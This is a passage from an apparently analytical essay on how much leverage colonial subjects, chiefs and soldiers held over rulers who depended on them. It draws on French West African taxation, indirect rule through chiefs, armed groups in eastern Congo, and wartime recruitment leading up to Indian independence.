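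Cogneau and Mo infer from this that fear of protest made officials cautious. The evidence is suggestive, but it covers only ten separate years and comes from the governors' own reports. When Cogneau and Mo compared only districts in the same colony and year, the estimated effect was similar in size but no longer statistically significant, except among districts with no previous conflict of any kind.

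The French response to local hardship suggests that the pause in tax increases was not simply consideration for people hit by the Depression. Thirteen districts had a severe drought in 1938 and got no tax reduction, and districts that grew crops for export got no relief when prices collapsed. Cogneau and Mo found no sign that drought or falling crop prices had set off protests, though their weather data are poor. On this evidence, officials responded to unrest but not to hardship alone.

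Their caution did not last either. The tax rose again after 1936 and kept rising until the war. In 1937, under a left-wing government in Paris, the administration exempted younger children in most of the colonies but also raised the rates.

### How small leverage could be

The protesters of 1933 therefore won, at most, about three years without further increases in a tax worth nine days' income. As a group, absent conscripts won nothing from the army. The government conceded little even though it depended on Africans for most of its daily work.

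The leverage of being needed may be greater than it appears, because a ruler who expects resistance asks for less. French quotas seldom took more than a tenth of the men aged twenty, and part of the reason may have been the memory of the revolts over recruitment during the First World War. *Colonial Taxation and Government Spending in British Africa, 1880-1940* (Frankema 2010) describes colonial states, mainly in British West Africa, that kept taxes low to avoid opposition and costly interventions by the army. Resistance did not always succeed. Cogneau and Mo mention that the British gave up on a head tax in the Gold Coast, but that in Sierra Leone they fought a war over a hut tax in 1898 and then collected it with the help of chiefs.

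But low taxes are weak evidence of leverage, since a poor colony with little trade would have paid little in any case. Frankema also found that taxes roughly doubled between 1910 and 1938, despite whatever had held them down at first. The average tax per head in eight British African colonies rose from 7.1 to 14.6 days of an unskilled town labourer's wages.

None of this refutes Sharp's central claim, because nothing like a general withdrawal of cooperation happened in French West Africa in these years. The chiefs and guards kept doing their jobs. Cogneau and Mo's findings concern ordinary people who refused individually or protested district by district. Cogneau and Mo leave open how far French coercion depended on the chiefs, who had more to withhold than any villager.

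Leverage explains only a little of the restraint empires showed toward people like these taxpayers. They would therefore lose less without it than the theory of withdrawn cooperation suggests, and people who were harder to replace would lose more. The taxpayers' leverage came from the trouble and expense of putting down protests in many districts at once. Cheaper policing would have reduced it, even if the French had still needed every franc of the tax.

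## Chiefs, clerks and informants

A district officer usually began with the amount of tax or the number of road workers he required, and gave each chief a share to supply. The chief divided his share among families, since he knew who had had a good harvest and who was likely to run away. A clerk listed the names the chief had chosen, and the chief's men or the government's guards collected the tax or the workers. The officer then learned about deaths, departures, failed crops and complaints from the same chief, through an interpreter, or from the same clerk's register. He used these reports to set the next year's demand.

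*On the Origins of Direct Rule* (Henn, Marchais and colleagues, 2024) describes how Belgian officials in the Congo divided the countryside into chiefdoms, counted the inhabitants and made the chiefs responsible for collecting taxes and supplying porters, workers and recruits for the colonial army. Where officials found no chief, or an unwilling one, they appointed their own. Chiefs often tried to protect their people from the quotas, but those who did not comply risked removal, prison or even death.

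### How thin the administration was

Richens (2009), in *The Economic Legacies of the 'Thin White Line'*, counted the Europeans in charge of provinces and districts in 33 African colonies, nearly all of them British, French or Belgian. In the late 1930s there were barely 3,000 of them for nearly 90 million Africans. The average was about 28,000 Africans to each administrator, but the ratio varied very widely. Richens found that before the Second World War Africans worked only as clerks, translators and messengers, not in the administration proper.

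| Colony, about 1937 | Africans per European administrator |
|---|---|
| French Congo | 5,800 |
| Belgian Congo | 15,100 |
| Kenya | 18,700 |
| Gold Coast | 39,200 |
| Nigeria | 56,400 |
| Rwanda | 67,100 |
| Niger | 203,100 |

The population figures are partly guesswork, but errors in them could hardly explain the wide gap between Niger and the French Congo. Richens suggests that colonies that took land for settlers, or pushed Africans into working for European companies, put more strain on local society and so needed more officials. Money mattered too, because each colony was supposed to pay for itself. In eight British colonies, the number of administrators grew by a quarter between 1925 and 1930, then fell by about 5 percent during the Depression.

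The Indian Civil Service of 1901 was spread even more thinly, with more than ten times as many people to each officer as the African average. This exaggerates the difference, since the service was only the top layer of British civil government in India. But most officers in Africa inherited no comparable bureaucracy and had to work through chiefs. A chief whom people obeyed for reasons unrelated to the government was harder to replace than a clerk, since the government could hire another clerk with the same training.

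### The problem of control

An officer who depended on a chief for information could not easily tell when the chief was lying. Henn and colleagues explain this difficulty with a model by the economist Jean Tirole. In the model, a ruler wants effort or payment from people he cannot observe, so he employs a better-informed supervisor to watch them. The people may bribe the supervisor to keep quiet, so the ruler has to make honest reporting more rewarding than the bribe.

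An example with invented numbers shows how much revenue an empire can lose when only the chief knows what a village can pay. Suppose the village can pay 100 after a good harvest and 60 after a bad one. An officer who always asks for 60 gives up 40 in every good year. If he relies on the chief's report, the villagers can offer the chief up to 40 to report a good harvest as bad. Suppose a secret 40 is worth only 25 to the chief, because he could lose his office for taking it. The officer can then get the truth by letting him keep 25 when he reports a good harvest, which leaves the officer 75 instead of 60.

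Now suppose the officer finds informants of his own, who recognise a good harvest half the time and never mistake a bad one for a good one. Without the chief he collects an average of 80 in good years, which is better than 75 if the informants cost him less than 5. A ruler can therefore drop an intermediary while still knowing much less than the intermediary does, so AI that supplied only patchy local knowledge might be enough.

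Chiefs and their rivals used their superior knowledge for much more than tax. Officials in the Gold Coast had agreed to govern by custom, so they had to accept arguments based on custom, and Africans knew the customs better than they did. One official complained that the manufacture of new traditions had risen "to the status of a rural industry". Chiefs fought one another in court over land, and farmers ultimately paid for it. British attempts to introduce individual rights to buy and sell land made little progress.

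According to Richens, the French tolerated slavery and even slave trading after their conquests in West Africa because they depended on the acquiescence of African elites. The people in slavery suffered for this concession. Intermediaries' leverage restrained how the empire treated them, but it sometimes made life worse for everyone below them.

*African Chiefs*, an article in *Public Choice*, offers a reason why chiefs became less considerate. Before colonial rule, West African chiefs competed to govern and lived off the revenue from governing, so they had to be responsive to their people. Under British rule, chiefs whose positions depended on the district officer had less to fear from their own villagers.

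### Which rulers the empires kept

In *An Institutional Theory of Direct and Indirect Rule*, Gerring and colleagues argue that the more centralised a society already was, the more indirectly its conqueror tended to rule it. A king with officials and tax collectors could pass a conqueror's orders down to the villages. Where each village governed itself, the conqueror had no such ruler to work through and had to build a hierarchy. They tested the idea on the age of imperialism and on the internal government of modern states.

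Müller-Crepon (2020), in *Continuity or Change?*, found that the theory holds for British Africa but not for French Africa. In eight British colonies, officials spent less administrative effort on regions that had been centralised before the conquest and gave more power to the local authorities there. Müller-Crepon's summary for the African Economic History Network gives the Fulani emirates of northern Nigeria and the kingdom of Buganda as examples. These regions had larger districts, fewer British administrators and local treasuries with bigger budgets. In French colonies the pattern was absent or reversed.

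African dynasties also survived more often under British rule than under French rule. Müller-Crepon used an encyclopedia of African rulers to follow more than a hundred kingdoms and other states after Britain or France colonised them. Under the French, seven in ten royal lines ended before independence, twice the British share. When Müller-Crepon allowed for differences in population, geography and economy, a state's chance of keeping its dynasty was still 25 to 32 percentage points higher under Britain. The estimate relies heavily on Nigeria, which supplies 42 percent of the states. Without Nigeria, the version with the most controls still shows a higher chance of survival under Britain, but the difference is no longer statistically significant.

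The encyclopedia is not always reliable either. It lists the royal line of Benin, in southern Nigeria, as ending in 1933, but *African Political Institutions and the Impact of Colonialism* (Bolt, Gardner and colleagues, 2022) traces the line up to independence. The paper reports that the British removed the dynasties of Benin in 1897 and Asante, in the Gold Coast, in 1900, then restored both because they made local administration easier.

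Müller-Crepon attributes the French record to a centralised blueprint for administration, a republican ideology hostile to kings, and more officials. French rule still depended on Africans. Richens quotes the historian Karen Fields, who concluded that colonial officials "ruled indirectly, whether or not they recognized the fact". A French commandant who abolished a kingdom still needed someone in each village to collect the tax. He removed the intermediaries with the largest followings and kept the ones he could most easily replace. Tofa's alliance with the French, which Boahen saw as a bid to keep Porto-Novo's independence, kept his dynasty on the throne only until 1941.

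Even where a dynasty survived, its ruler could lose his throne. About one ruler in ten did so in an ordinary year before colonisation. In the first year of colonial rule, 35 percent did under the British and almost half under the French. The British needed an emir in Kano, but they could replace the one they found there.

An old institution can survive, outwardly unchanged, while power within it passes to different people. In *Precolonial Elites and Colonial Redistribution of Political Power*, Hartnett and Saleh use records of the members of Egypt's parliament to argue that colonial rulers shift power towards the elites whose interests best fit their own.

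### Chiefs without standing

The British could restore a king in Asante because people there recognised one. Igbo villages in south-eastern Nigeria governed themselves through councils, lineage groups and secret societies, and many were divided into two halves that kept each other in check. The British wanted individuals they could deal with, so they gave chosen men a warrant, a document entitling them to sit on a new local court. These *warrant chiefs* enforced British demands, and their authority came from the warrant.

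The system failed when the British tried to tax people through it. They began taxing men in the south-east in 1927. Lyons reports in *The Women's War Breaks Out* that prices for palm oil and palm kernels, the region's main products, then fell by up to 12 percent in 1929 alone. When officials began a census of women, many feared that a tax on women would follow. Late that year, women from six ethnic groups rose in protest. *Tax and Women* (2022) traces the outbreak to the town of Oloko and describes a well-organised movement that attacked the native courts, the warrant chiefs and foreign businesses. In testimony reprinted in *Peasants, Depression, and Rural Revolts*, one witness told the official inquiry that the women also wanted "the tax on men to be abolished".

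The British called these events the Aba Riots, and the women called them the Women's War. They had many causes besides the warrant chiefs' lack of standing. The hut tax had set off a war in Sierra Leone in 1898. *Tax and Women* lists corrupt courts and a change in how merchants measured palm produce among the grievances. But Bolt and colleagues find that the warrant chiefs had been poor at raising taxes because people did not regard them as legitimate. The chiefs also could not persuade anyone that the census was harmless.

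The British response suggests that officials agreed with this diagnosis. Fearing another expensive conflict, they collected hundreds of reports on how people in Nigeria had traditionally governed themselves. In the 1930s they replaced the warrant chiefs with clan councils, each covering several villages. By the late 1940s, 91 of the 95 local treasuries in eastern Nigeria were under councils not headed by a chief. The women had changed who governed them, which is more than the taxpayers of French West Africa achieved, but much of the real authority stayed with village councils and the heads of families.

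Bolt and colleagues think that, in general, inventing a despot cost more than working with whatever institutions people accepted. In their data on 463 local units in British Africa around 1950, only 17 percent of local authorities consisted of a chief alone, while 35 percent had a chief with a council and 48 percent had only a council. This is good evidence against the common picture of an all-powerful chief in every district. It is weaker evidence about the earlier decades, when *African Chiefs* and other critical works argue that chiefs escaped control, because by 1950 the British had spent twenty years reforming local government.

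Richens's figures for Nigeria fit this account. In the north, where the emirs had their own bureaucracies and courts, there were about 65,000 Africans to each British administrator in 1912 and 64,000 in 1938. In the south the number fell from 60,000 to 45,000 in the same period, and the police force was much larger despite the smaller population. The likelier reason for the difference is that the emirs supplied authority that the British had to provide themselves in the south. The south's greater export revenue might explain it instead, but the government moved money from south to north.

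### Armed groups and village chiefs in eastern Congo

Colonial records seldom show what happened in a single village from year to year, but Henn and colleagues were able to trace this in a modern case. Since the 1990s hundreds of armed groups have ruled parts of eastern Congo, where village chiefs hold office by custom and act as guardians of the land. In 2015 researchers visited 106 villages in North Kivu province, all with a mine or a cash crop, and asked residents and local experts to reconstruct who had ruled each village every year since 1990 and who had done what. The data cover 306 chiefs and 249 periods of control by 41 armed organisations, including the Congolese army and police. The periods lasted about four years on average.

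The groups were armed but still delegated much of their work to chiefs. Chiefs organised head tax collection in 68 percent of the periods, administered justice in 23 percent, and ran the village in 26 percent. In 25 percent, they held public meetings to persuade people that the group deserved their support. Foreign-backed and foreign groups, which had the least standing of their own, were the most reliant on chiefs for these meetings and for finding recruits.

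The Mayi-Mayi Padiri, a local militia in the neighbouring province of South Kivu, posted soldiers at each mine to collect taxes for headquarters but usually left the household tax to the chiefs. Soldiers can watch a mine, but to tax households they need to know who lives in each one and what it can afford.

Henn and colleagues measured a chief's power with an index of 23 indicators, such as whether he had been properly enthroned, how well he could mobilise people, and whether villagers believed he could control rain or protect them from theft. Groups delegated more to powerful chiefs, especially justice and the running of the village, though not taxation. The overall link was only marginally significant with the full index, which rests partly on opinion, but it was stronger when the researchers predicted a chief's power from facts such as his relation to the previous chief. Groups also delegated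 more to chiefs who shared the villagers' ethnicity and less to chiefs who shared the group's own, so they relied most on chiefs who had a following that they lacked.

As a group stayed longer, it took over the administration of justice from the chief and added tolls, market taxes, taxes on mills and forced loans. The chief's campaigns on its behalf dwindled, and the group did not replace them with its own. Henn and colleagues conclude that indirect rule is temporary and lasts until rulers know enough, or people accept them enough, to do without local elites. If they are right, a chief who helps a new ruler win acceptance is also helping to make himself dispensable.

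The evidence for that conclusion is strongest for justice. In taxation, the chiefs' share of the work grew slightly, while the groups added taxes of their own, mostly on roads, markets and mills, where a few armed men can collect without knowing anyone's name. The researchers had no yearly data on recruitment or village administration, so they could not track changes in either. They also did not measure what the groups learned. They inferred learning from the shift, which growing confidence or force could also explain. All the evidence depends on people's memories, which go as far back as 25 years.

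The longer colonial record is also hard to reconcile with a general rule that chiefs are temporary. Two thirds of the dynasties in British Africa lasted until independence, although officials had half a century or more to learn to replace them. In Congo itself, President Mobutu tried in the late 1960s to abolish customary authority and govern directly, but resistance forced him to give up. He may have lacked the capacity to replace the chiefs, but he also faced people who did not want to lose them.

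### Two paths to direct rule

Mobutu's failure suggests that the risk of revolt, as well as knowledge, affects whether a ruler governs directly. Some theorists expect direct rule where revolt is very likely, others where it is very unlikely. *Indirect rule and mass threat* (Broman 2023) presents a formal model in which each condition can lead to direct rule by a separate route, and the same change in circumstances can have opposite effects on the two routes.

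Egypt in 1882, where the British took charge after Urabi's revolt, looks like the first route.

Colonial Mexico, which Garfias and Sellars studied, shows how an empire can stop relying on local elites when the threat of rebellion is low. After the Spanish conquest the indigenous population fell by around 90 percent, mostly from disease, but the losses varied greatly from place to place. Where most people had died, local elites had little tax or labour left to extract, so they had less reason to fight for their position and less means to do it. The survivors were also less able to rebel, so the Crown gained little by leaving the elites in charge as a safeguard, and it took political control from them. The elites had lost their leverage because their service was worth much less to the Crown and overruling them carried much less risk. This explanation doesn't require the Crown to have learned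 how to govern a village.

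## Colonial soldiers and the rights they won

The local elites of colonial Mexico lost their leverage when their service became less valuable. In the French and British colonies, by contrast, the First World War made the service of men of military age far more valuable to their rulers within months, and left those rulers with fewer troops to spare for compelling it. If being needed gives subject peoples bargaining power, it should show in what the rulers promised these men and how much of it they delivered.

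### Citizenship for four towns

France had used West African troops since 1857, when the governor of Senegal formed the first permanent battalion of *tirailleurs sénégalais*, or Senegalese riflemen. The force kept that name even when most of its men came from elsewhere in West Africa. Many early recruits were slaves, as Richard Fogarty explains in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. The army paid the enlistment bonus to the owner, and the "freed" man then owed the army twelve to fourteen years of service. In 1910 an officer, Charles Mangin, argued that African soldiers could make up for France's low birth rate in a war with Germany. A 1912 decree allowed conscription wherever volunteers were too few. Officials gave chiefs quotas, and the chiefs often filled them with younger sons, the poor and the sick.

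The people of Dakar, Gorée, Rufisque and Saint-Louis, four coastal towns in Senegal known as the Four Communes, were in a much better position. The towns were among the oldest French posts in the region. Their African inhabitants, the *originaires*, voted for a deputy to the parliament in Paris and could use French courts, while Muslim tribunals dealt with their marriages. A decree of 1912 threatened this status, bringing it closer to that of other West Africans, who were French subjects without political rights. In 1914 the originaires elected Blaise Diagne, a customs official from Gorée and the first black African to sit in the French parliament, largely to defend their status.

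Zimmerman (2011), in *Living Beyond Boundaries*, describes how Diagne then used the war by proposing that originaires serve in the regular French army, as every male citizen had to, instead of in the colonial army with the tirailleurs. Parliament agreed in October 1915. Once originaires were doing a citizen's duty, it was harder to argue that they were not citizens, and a second law followed on 29 September 1916. Its single article, printed in full in the Journal officiel de la Guinée française (1916), declares that natives of the communes and their descendants "are and remain" French citizens, subject to military service. They also kept their Muslim family law, including the right to have several wives.

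According to Kopytoff's *French Citizens and Muslim Law* (2015), the law's promoters presented it as an aid to recruitment. But it obliged only 6,000 or 7,000 men to serve, while France mobilised eight million at home, so France can hardly have needed the originaires for their numbers. The originaires had a deputy who could put a bill before parliament, and French practice already partly recognised their claim. Their small number also helped, because it made granting them citizenship a small concession.

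In West Africa a private who was a citizen earned 1.50 francs a day, twice a tirailleur's pay, and received 250 francs on discharge instead of 50. Some originaires still thought enlisting was a bad deal. Pierre Salla enlisted as an originaire in 1915, disliked the army and told his commander that he came from a village outside the communes. An inquiry confirmed this, and Salla lost his citizenship and went to prison for falsifying his identity. The lieutenant-governor of Senegal expected to find perhaps 1,500 of the 9,000 men on his recruitment rosters.

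### The price of a recruit in 1918

In the winter of 1915 to 1916, recruiters in French West Africa took almost 52,000 men. Villagers fled as the recruiting parties approached, and armed resistance broke out. By January 1918, French officials estimated that nearly 100,000 people had crossed into neighbouring colonies to avoid conscription. The administration slowed recruitment, and the next drive raised only about 12,000 men. Georges Clemenceau, who became prime minister in November 1917, wanted many more and asked Diagne to find them.

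Diagne negotiated before he accepted. *The French colonial army, 1914-18*, published by the French defence ministry's Chemins de mémoire, mentions seven decrees of 14 January 1918 that offered recruits and their families protected jobs, allowances and exemptions. Recruits also got larger bonuses, freedom from tax while they served and an easier route to citizenship. Diagne obtained promises of new schools for the colony, including a full *lycée* (academic secondary school). He reported directly to ministers in Paris, and his authority rivalled that of the governor-general, Joost van Vollenhoven. Van Vollenhoven resigned, joined a regiment and died at the front that July.

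The drive raised about 63,000 men in French West Africa, five times as many as the previous drive, and met little resistance. Diagne persuaded chiefs to enlist their own sons. France gave these men better terms than any earlier recruits because it wanted them badly and had reason to fear another revolt. Most never fought because the war ended before they finished training.

*Sortie de guerre en terre d'empire* (Beucher, 2021) reports that after the war France promoted few Africans to officer rank, made very few of them citizens and paid demobilisation bonuses slowly. The head tax remained, as did the *indigénat*, the rules under which officials could punish subjects without a trial, although Diagne had obtained a partial exemption for veterans. *L'accès à la citoyenneté française des indigènes* (Rahouadj, 2021) attributes the small number of new citizens between the wars to a complicated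 procedure that left the decision to colonial officials.

The authorities had feared the return of men with more medals than their chiefs, and they kept some of these veterans under surveillance. To general surprise, no major revolt occurred in 1919. That year France extended the obligation to serve but not the rights. A decree of 30 July introduced the peacetime lottery that easily filled the army's quotas between the wars. Diagne's success had helped persuade Clemenceau that conscription could continue, because it showed that the army could raise tens of thousands of West Africans without a rebellion. In terms of the earlier illustration, Diagne's drive had lowered K, the expected cost of compulsion.

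### Why the troop figures differ

Sources give very different totals for the same West African soldiers, mostly because they count different things.

| Number of men | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 134,000 | Tirailleurs who served on the Western Front | 1914-1918-online |
| 152,000 | Recruits from French West Africa, September 1914 to 1918, in a later official tally | Zimmerman |
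| 161,000 | Men recruited during the war | 1914-1918-online |
| 181,500 | "Senegalese" who served between 1914 and 1918 | Chemins de mémoire |
| 192,000 | The 161,000 plus 31,000 men already in the army in 1914 | 1914-1918-online |

Sources differ on some of these figures. *Du soleil et de la gloire*, a French account of the colonial troops, also gives 134,000 but applies it to the Western Front and Salonika together. The figure of 63,000 for the 1918 recruitment drive covers French West Africa, while the totals of 72,500 and 77,000 cover a larger area, apparently including French Equatorial Africa. By most counts, about 30,000 tirailleurs died.

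Totals for all French colonies are harder to reconcile. One article in 1914-1918-online counts nearly 475,000 wartime recruits, in addition to about 90,000 colonial troops already in uniform. *The Great War and the Warfare–Welfare Nexus* (Schmitt and Shriwise, 2023) repeats an older figure of 845,000 soldiers. The higher figure probably includes labourers France brought from its colonies to work in factories and on farms, and may also include settlers. The lower figure is a better guide to how many colonial subjects France recruited as soldiers.

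### Algeria's smaller concession

Algeria supplied about 140,000 of those recruits, nearly as many as West Africa. On 4 February 1919 the French parliament passed a law named after Charles Jonnart, the governor-general. It gave roughly 400,000 Muslim men a vote in local elections and let Muslim councillors take part in choosing mayors. It also simplified the path to full citizenship for men who met certain conditions, such as army service. But applicants had to give up Muslim law in matters such as marriage and inheritance, which many Algerians regarded as abandoning their religion, and very few applied.

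The originaires of Senegal had become citizens without any such condition, although they supplied only a small fraction as many soldiers, so the number of soldiers cannot explain who got full rights. Algeria's several hundred thousand European settlers had their own deputies in Paris and opposed even the modest law of 1919. Equal citizenship for nearly five million Muslims would have ended the settlers' control of Algerian politics, whereas citizenship for the Four Communes changed little outside them. A large population can supply more soldiers, but giving it equal rights requires the ruler to give up more power. France found it easier to reward such populations with allowances and local votes.

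### French and British West Africa compared

Schmitt and Shriwise compared what the war did for people in the neighbouring French and British colonies of West Africa, where conditions were broadly similar. They used archives and earlier histories, and they call their study exploratory.

Researchers found some gains in social protection in French West Africa. Recruiting commissions rejected most of the men chiefs presented, and in some districts accepted only one in ten. Officials concluded that they needed healthier Africans. A school in Dakar began training African assistant doctors, midwives and pharmacists in 1918, and the army's health services became the basis of civilian ones. The minister of colonies justified the new lycée by citing the "heroic sacrifices" of West Africans, and other schools gave priority to soldiers' sons. These measures achieved little in practice, and they reached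 colonial subjects less than citizens.

People in British West Africa gained almost nothing. Between 25,000 and 30,000 West Africans served Britain as soldiers, none of them in Europe. Across the continent Britain mobilised over a million Africans, mostly as carriers of food and weapons, and more than a fifth of the carriers died. In Nigeria a soldier needed at least twelve years of good service to earn a gratuity, the lump sum that most men received instead of a pension. The government stopped accepting claims in September 1925, with about a third of the money due still unpaid. Nigeria had also taken on £6 million of Britain's war debt, which left little money for anything new.

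One explanation is that Britain needed West Africans on European battlefields less than France did. Britain had the largest navy in the world and could call on Australia, Canada and its other self-governing dominions, which supplied most of the men it raised overseas outside India. But it could not have fought in Africa without carriers, because disease killed pack animals and there were few motor vehicles. The carriers still got almost nothing, because chiefs could supply more of them by the methods already used for forced labour.

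The difference could also have come from Diagne, who had no counterpart in London. He could appeal to French officials' tradition of *assimilation*, the idea that colonial subjects might become French. Schmitt and Shriwise themselves emphasise what men learned in Europe. In August 1918 soldiers on leave in Guinea started major strikes in its capital, Conakry, and officials thought French workers had influenced them. Carriers who had never left Africa had no such contacts, and the authorities did not treat them as veterans.

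Some of the French gains were not concessions. An army that wants fit recruits has reason to treat their diseases even if nobody asks it to. The medical school fits this description, while the lycée, which Diagne had demanded, looks more like the result of a bargain. People can therefore benefit from being needed without having any leverage, but the benefit is just as likely to stop when the need does.

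The comparison covers only two empires, which differ in many ways, so it cannot show which explanation matters most. India is a useful check because the British government depended heavily on colonial soldiers there.

### India's soldiers and India's politicians

In 1914 the Indian army had about 194,000 Indian combatants. By the end of 1919 it had recruited another 877,000, along with 563,000 non-combatants, more than all of Britain's other colonies and dominions combined. Over a million served overseas. Indian troops helped hold the line at Ypres in Belgium in the autumn of 1914, when the empire had no other trained regulars to send.

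The British recruited mainly from peoples they classed as "martial races" and barred most other Indians from fighting units. About 60 percent of the combat troops raised in India during the war came from Punjab, in the north-west. Bengal, with about 23 million male inhabitants, had one combat battalion at the front when the war ended.

The army offered Punjabis more as the war went on, adding free rations, better pay and pensions, and from late 1917 a signing bonus of 50 rupees. The government also set aside 180,000 acres of irrigated land for men who distinguished themselves. Then in May 1918 Michael O'Dwyer, the lieutenant-governor, gave each district and village a recruitment quota. Officials who missed their quotas lost their jobs, and tax collectors fined or publicly beat villagers who would not supply men. This pattern fits a ruler who raises his offer until forcing men to serve becomes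 cheaper than attracting them.

The political concessions went mostly to Indians other than the soldiers. On 20 August 1917 Edwin Montagu, the minister responsible for India, told the House of Commons that British policy was "the progressive realisation of responsible government" in India, within the empire. No British government had said so before. Both the war and Indian politicians had made this seem urgent. In December 1916 the Indian National Congress, the main nationalist organisation, had agreed on joint demands with the Muslim League. The surrender of a largely Indian force at Kut in Mesopotamia earlier that year had also damaged the reputation of the government of India, which had organised the campaign.

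Many of these politicians were lawyers and other educated townsmen with little connection to the army. Their leverage came from the trouble they could cause while Britain was fighting elsewhere. Some also offered to help. Gandhi toured villages in Gujarat in 1918 to recruit soldiers, hoping that loyal service would bring self-government closer, but few men enlisted.

The Government of India Act of December 1919 carried out part of Montagu's promise. In the provinces, Indian ministers who answered to elected councils took charge of subjects such as education, health and agriculture. British governors kept control of police, justice and most of the money. The viceroy, who headed the government of India, could still override the central legislature. About five million people, including many former soldiers, could vote for the provincial councils, out of a population of well over 200 million.

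Before the act passed, the government had already moved to suppress opposition. In March 1919 it enacted the Rowlatt Act, which continued wartime powers to detain people without trial and to try political cases without a jury. Every elected Indian member of the central legislature opposed it. Gandhi called for a day of protest, and disturbances followed in several cities, including Amritsar in Punjab, where a mob killed several Europeans. On 13 April Brigadier-General Reginald Dyer led fifty riflemen into an enclosed ground in Amritsar where thousands of unarmed people had gathered. Without warning the crowd, he ordered his men to fire, and they stopped only when their ammunition ran low. The official count was 379 dead, and Congress estimated about a thousand.

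Amritsar was in Punjab, the province that had sent the most soldiers, and the riflemen were Indians and Nepalese Gurkhas. Punjab's wartime service did not protect its people after the war, and Dyer easily found troops who would obey him. Britain still passed the promised reforms eight months after the massacre. It gave limited power to politicians who would work with it and used force against people who pushed for more.

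### The Second World War

In September 1939 the viceroy, Lord Linlithgow, declared India at war without consulting any Indian party, and the Congress ministers who governed most of the provinces resigned. Recruits still came, and the Indian army grew from about 200,000 men to some 2.5 million by 1945, the largest volunteer army in history. The British also had to open its higher ranks to Indians, and the number of Indian officers grew from a few hundred to many thousands.

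Britain's need for Indian support was greatest early in 1942. Japan took Singapore in February and Rangoon, the capital of British Burma, in March, and President Roosevelt was pressing Churchill to make India an offer. Later in March Stafford Cripps, a member of the war cabinet, brought one to Delhi. It would have let India draw up its own constitution after the war, with the right to leave the Commonwealth, though any province could stay out of the new state. Until then Indian leaders would join the viceroy's government, while Britain kept control of defence. Congress wanted real power at once and refused.

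Cripps's offer was much larger than Montagu's and came at the worst moment of the war, as the theory of leverage predicts. But it put off most of the concessions it promised until Britain would need India less, which gave Congress good reason to refuse it.

In August 1942 Congress demanded that the British leave at once. The British arrested its leaders overnight, and crowds attacked railways, police stations and telegraph lines across northern India. The viceroy, Linlithgow, told Churchill that this was the most serious rebellion since 1857, when a large part of the East India Company's Indian army had mutinied. The government used more than fifty battalions to suppress it and arrested tens of thousands of people. The army and most of the police obeyed orders, and recruitment continued at tens of thousands a month. Congress could not make Britain give way because it could not get the soldiers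 to disobey.

The loyalty of Indian soldiers became less certain after the war. Indian prisoners of war and civilians from South-East Asia had fought beside the Japanese in the Indian National Army, led by Subhas Chandra Bose, a former president of Congress. From November 1945 the British tried three of its officers, a Hindu, a Muslim and a Sikh, for treason at the Red Fort in Delhi. That choice of defendants united Indian opinion against the trial. Congress organised the defence, and protests spread through the cities. The court sentenced the men to transportation for life. Claude Auchinleck, the commander-in-chief, cancelled the sentences in January 1946 and told his senior officers that enforcing them would probably have led to mutiny and the break-up of the army.

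Sailors of the Royal Indian Navy mutinied in Bombay on 18 February 1946, at first over bad food and racial insults. Within days the mutiny involved up to 20,000 men and 78 ships. Workers in Bombay went on strike in support, and more than 200 people died in the fighting there. The sailors gave up on 23 February, after leaders of both Congress and the Muslim League urged them to. Congress expected to govern India soon and wanted to inherit a disciplined navy.

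In these months British officials wrote frankly about their dependence on Indians. At the end of 1945 Auchinleck judged that if Indian forces as a whole became unreliable, the British troops in the country probably could not control it. Lord Wavell, Linlithgow's successor, warned London in 1946 that Britain could not govern all of India beyond the spring of 1948. When the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, objected to leaving so quickly, the prime minister, Clement Attlee, replied in January 1947 that Britain had always governed India through Indians and could not carry on without tens of thousands of minor officials. In February Attlee announced that Britain would leave by June 1948. It left in August 1947, after dividing the country into India and Pakistan.

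### Why Britain left

Attlee's letter reads like a summary of Robinson's theory, but it doesn't settle how much the soldiers contributed to independence. Rival explanations include the growth of nationalism, Britain's debts and American pressure.

The naval mutiny cannot have been decisive by itself, because the cabinet decided in January 1946, before it began, to send three ministers to negotiate independence. Only the announcement came afterward. A remark often attributed to Attlee, that Bose's army and the mutiny forced Britain out while Gandhi's influence was minimal, is weak evidence because it rests on one Indian judge's recollection, written down some twenty years after the conversation. The trials are more important, because Auchinleck's explanation shows that doubt about the army was already changing decisions.

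Nationalism better explains why Britain had to leave at all. Congress had spent decades building an organisation that reached into the villages, and its sweeping victories in the elections of 1945 and 1946 left the British with no comparable party to govern through outside the Muslim areas. Nationalism also did much to make the loyalty of soldiers and officials doubtful. Attlee told parliament in March 1946 that the national idea had spread everywhere, perhaps not least among soldiers who had served in the war. By then about half of the Indian Civil Service was Indian, and its members had to consider who would employ them next.

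Britain ended the war owing India about £1.3 billion, mostly because it had agreed to pay for Indian troops and supplies used abroad. Before the war, Indian taxpayers had paid for an army that Britain could use. The debt made India worth less to Britain. Reinforcing the garrison would also have meant keeping British conscripts in uniform when their families and employers wanted them home. But debt alone did not make Britain give up colonies. From 1948 it fought a long war in Malaya, whose rubber and tin earned dollars. There it could rely on British, Gurkha and Malay troops against an insurgency drawn mostly from the Chinese minority. Holding 400 million Indians without Indian help would have been much harder.

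American pressure does not explain the timing of Indian independence well. The pressure was strongest in 1942, when Britain made an offer but kept control, and the Truman administration pressed much less hard in 1946 and 1947. Attlee's Labour Party had favoured Indian self-government for years, but it is hard to tell how much it acted from conviction and how much from necessity, since both led to the same policy.

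Nationalism probably made Indian independence unavoidable, while unreliable soldiers and officials probably determined its date. Britain's debt made the alternative, a large British army of occupation, too expensive to consider seriously. The soldiers therefore seem to have had great leverage in 1946, though few of them had bargained for more than better food or pay. Congress benefited from that leverage because it had an organisation ready to use it.

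### When service paid off

Military service won colonial soldiers lasting rights mainly when someone could press their claim while the ruler still needed them. Diagne did this for the originaires, and other African deputies did it on a larger scale after the Second World War, in which nearly 200,000 men from French West Africa had served. In 1946 the French parliament, which now included more Africans, abolished forced labour and made all colonial subjects citizens, though their votes still counted for less than those of Europeans. Colonies without deputies could also be promised rights. Japan offered Koreans seats in its legislature in 1945, after it had begun to conscript them.

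Soldiers who demanded payment on their own, when the fighting had moved elsewhere, were in danger. In December 1944, West African soldiers who had been held prisoner by the Germans refused to leave the camp at Thiaroye, near Dakar, until the army gave them their back pay. French-led troops opened fire. The official death toll was 35, but many historians think the true number was higher.

Demobilised men could no longer withhold their service, but they kept their training and grievances, which robot soldiers presumably would not do. Their achievements depended on whether they could act together. After the First World War, France's colonial veterans lived too far apart to form a strong movement. In Guinea they led strikes by dockers and railwaymen, and officials called them troublemakers, but they seem to have clashed more with their chiefs than with the French.

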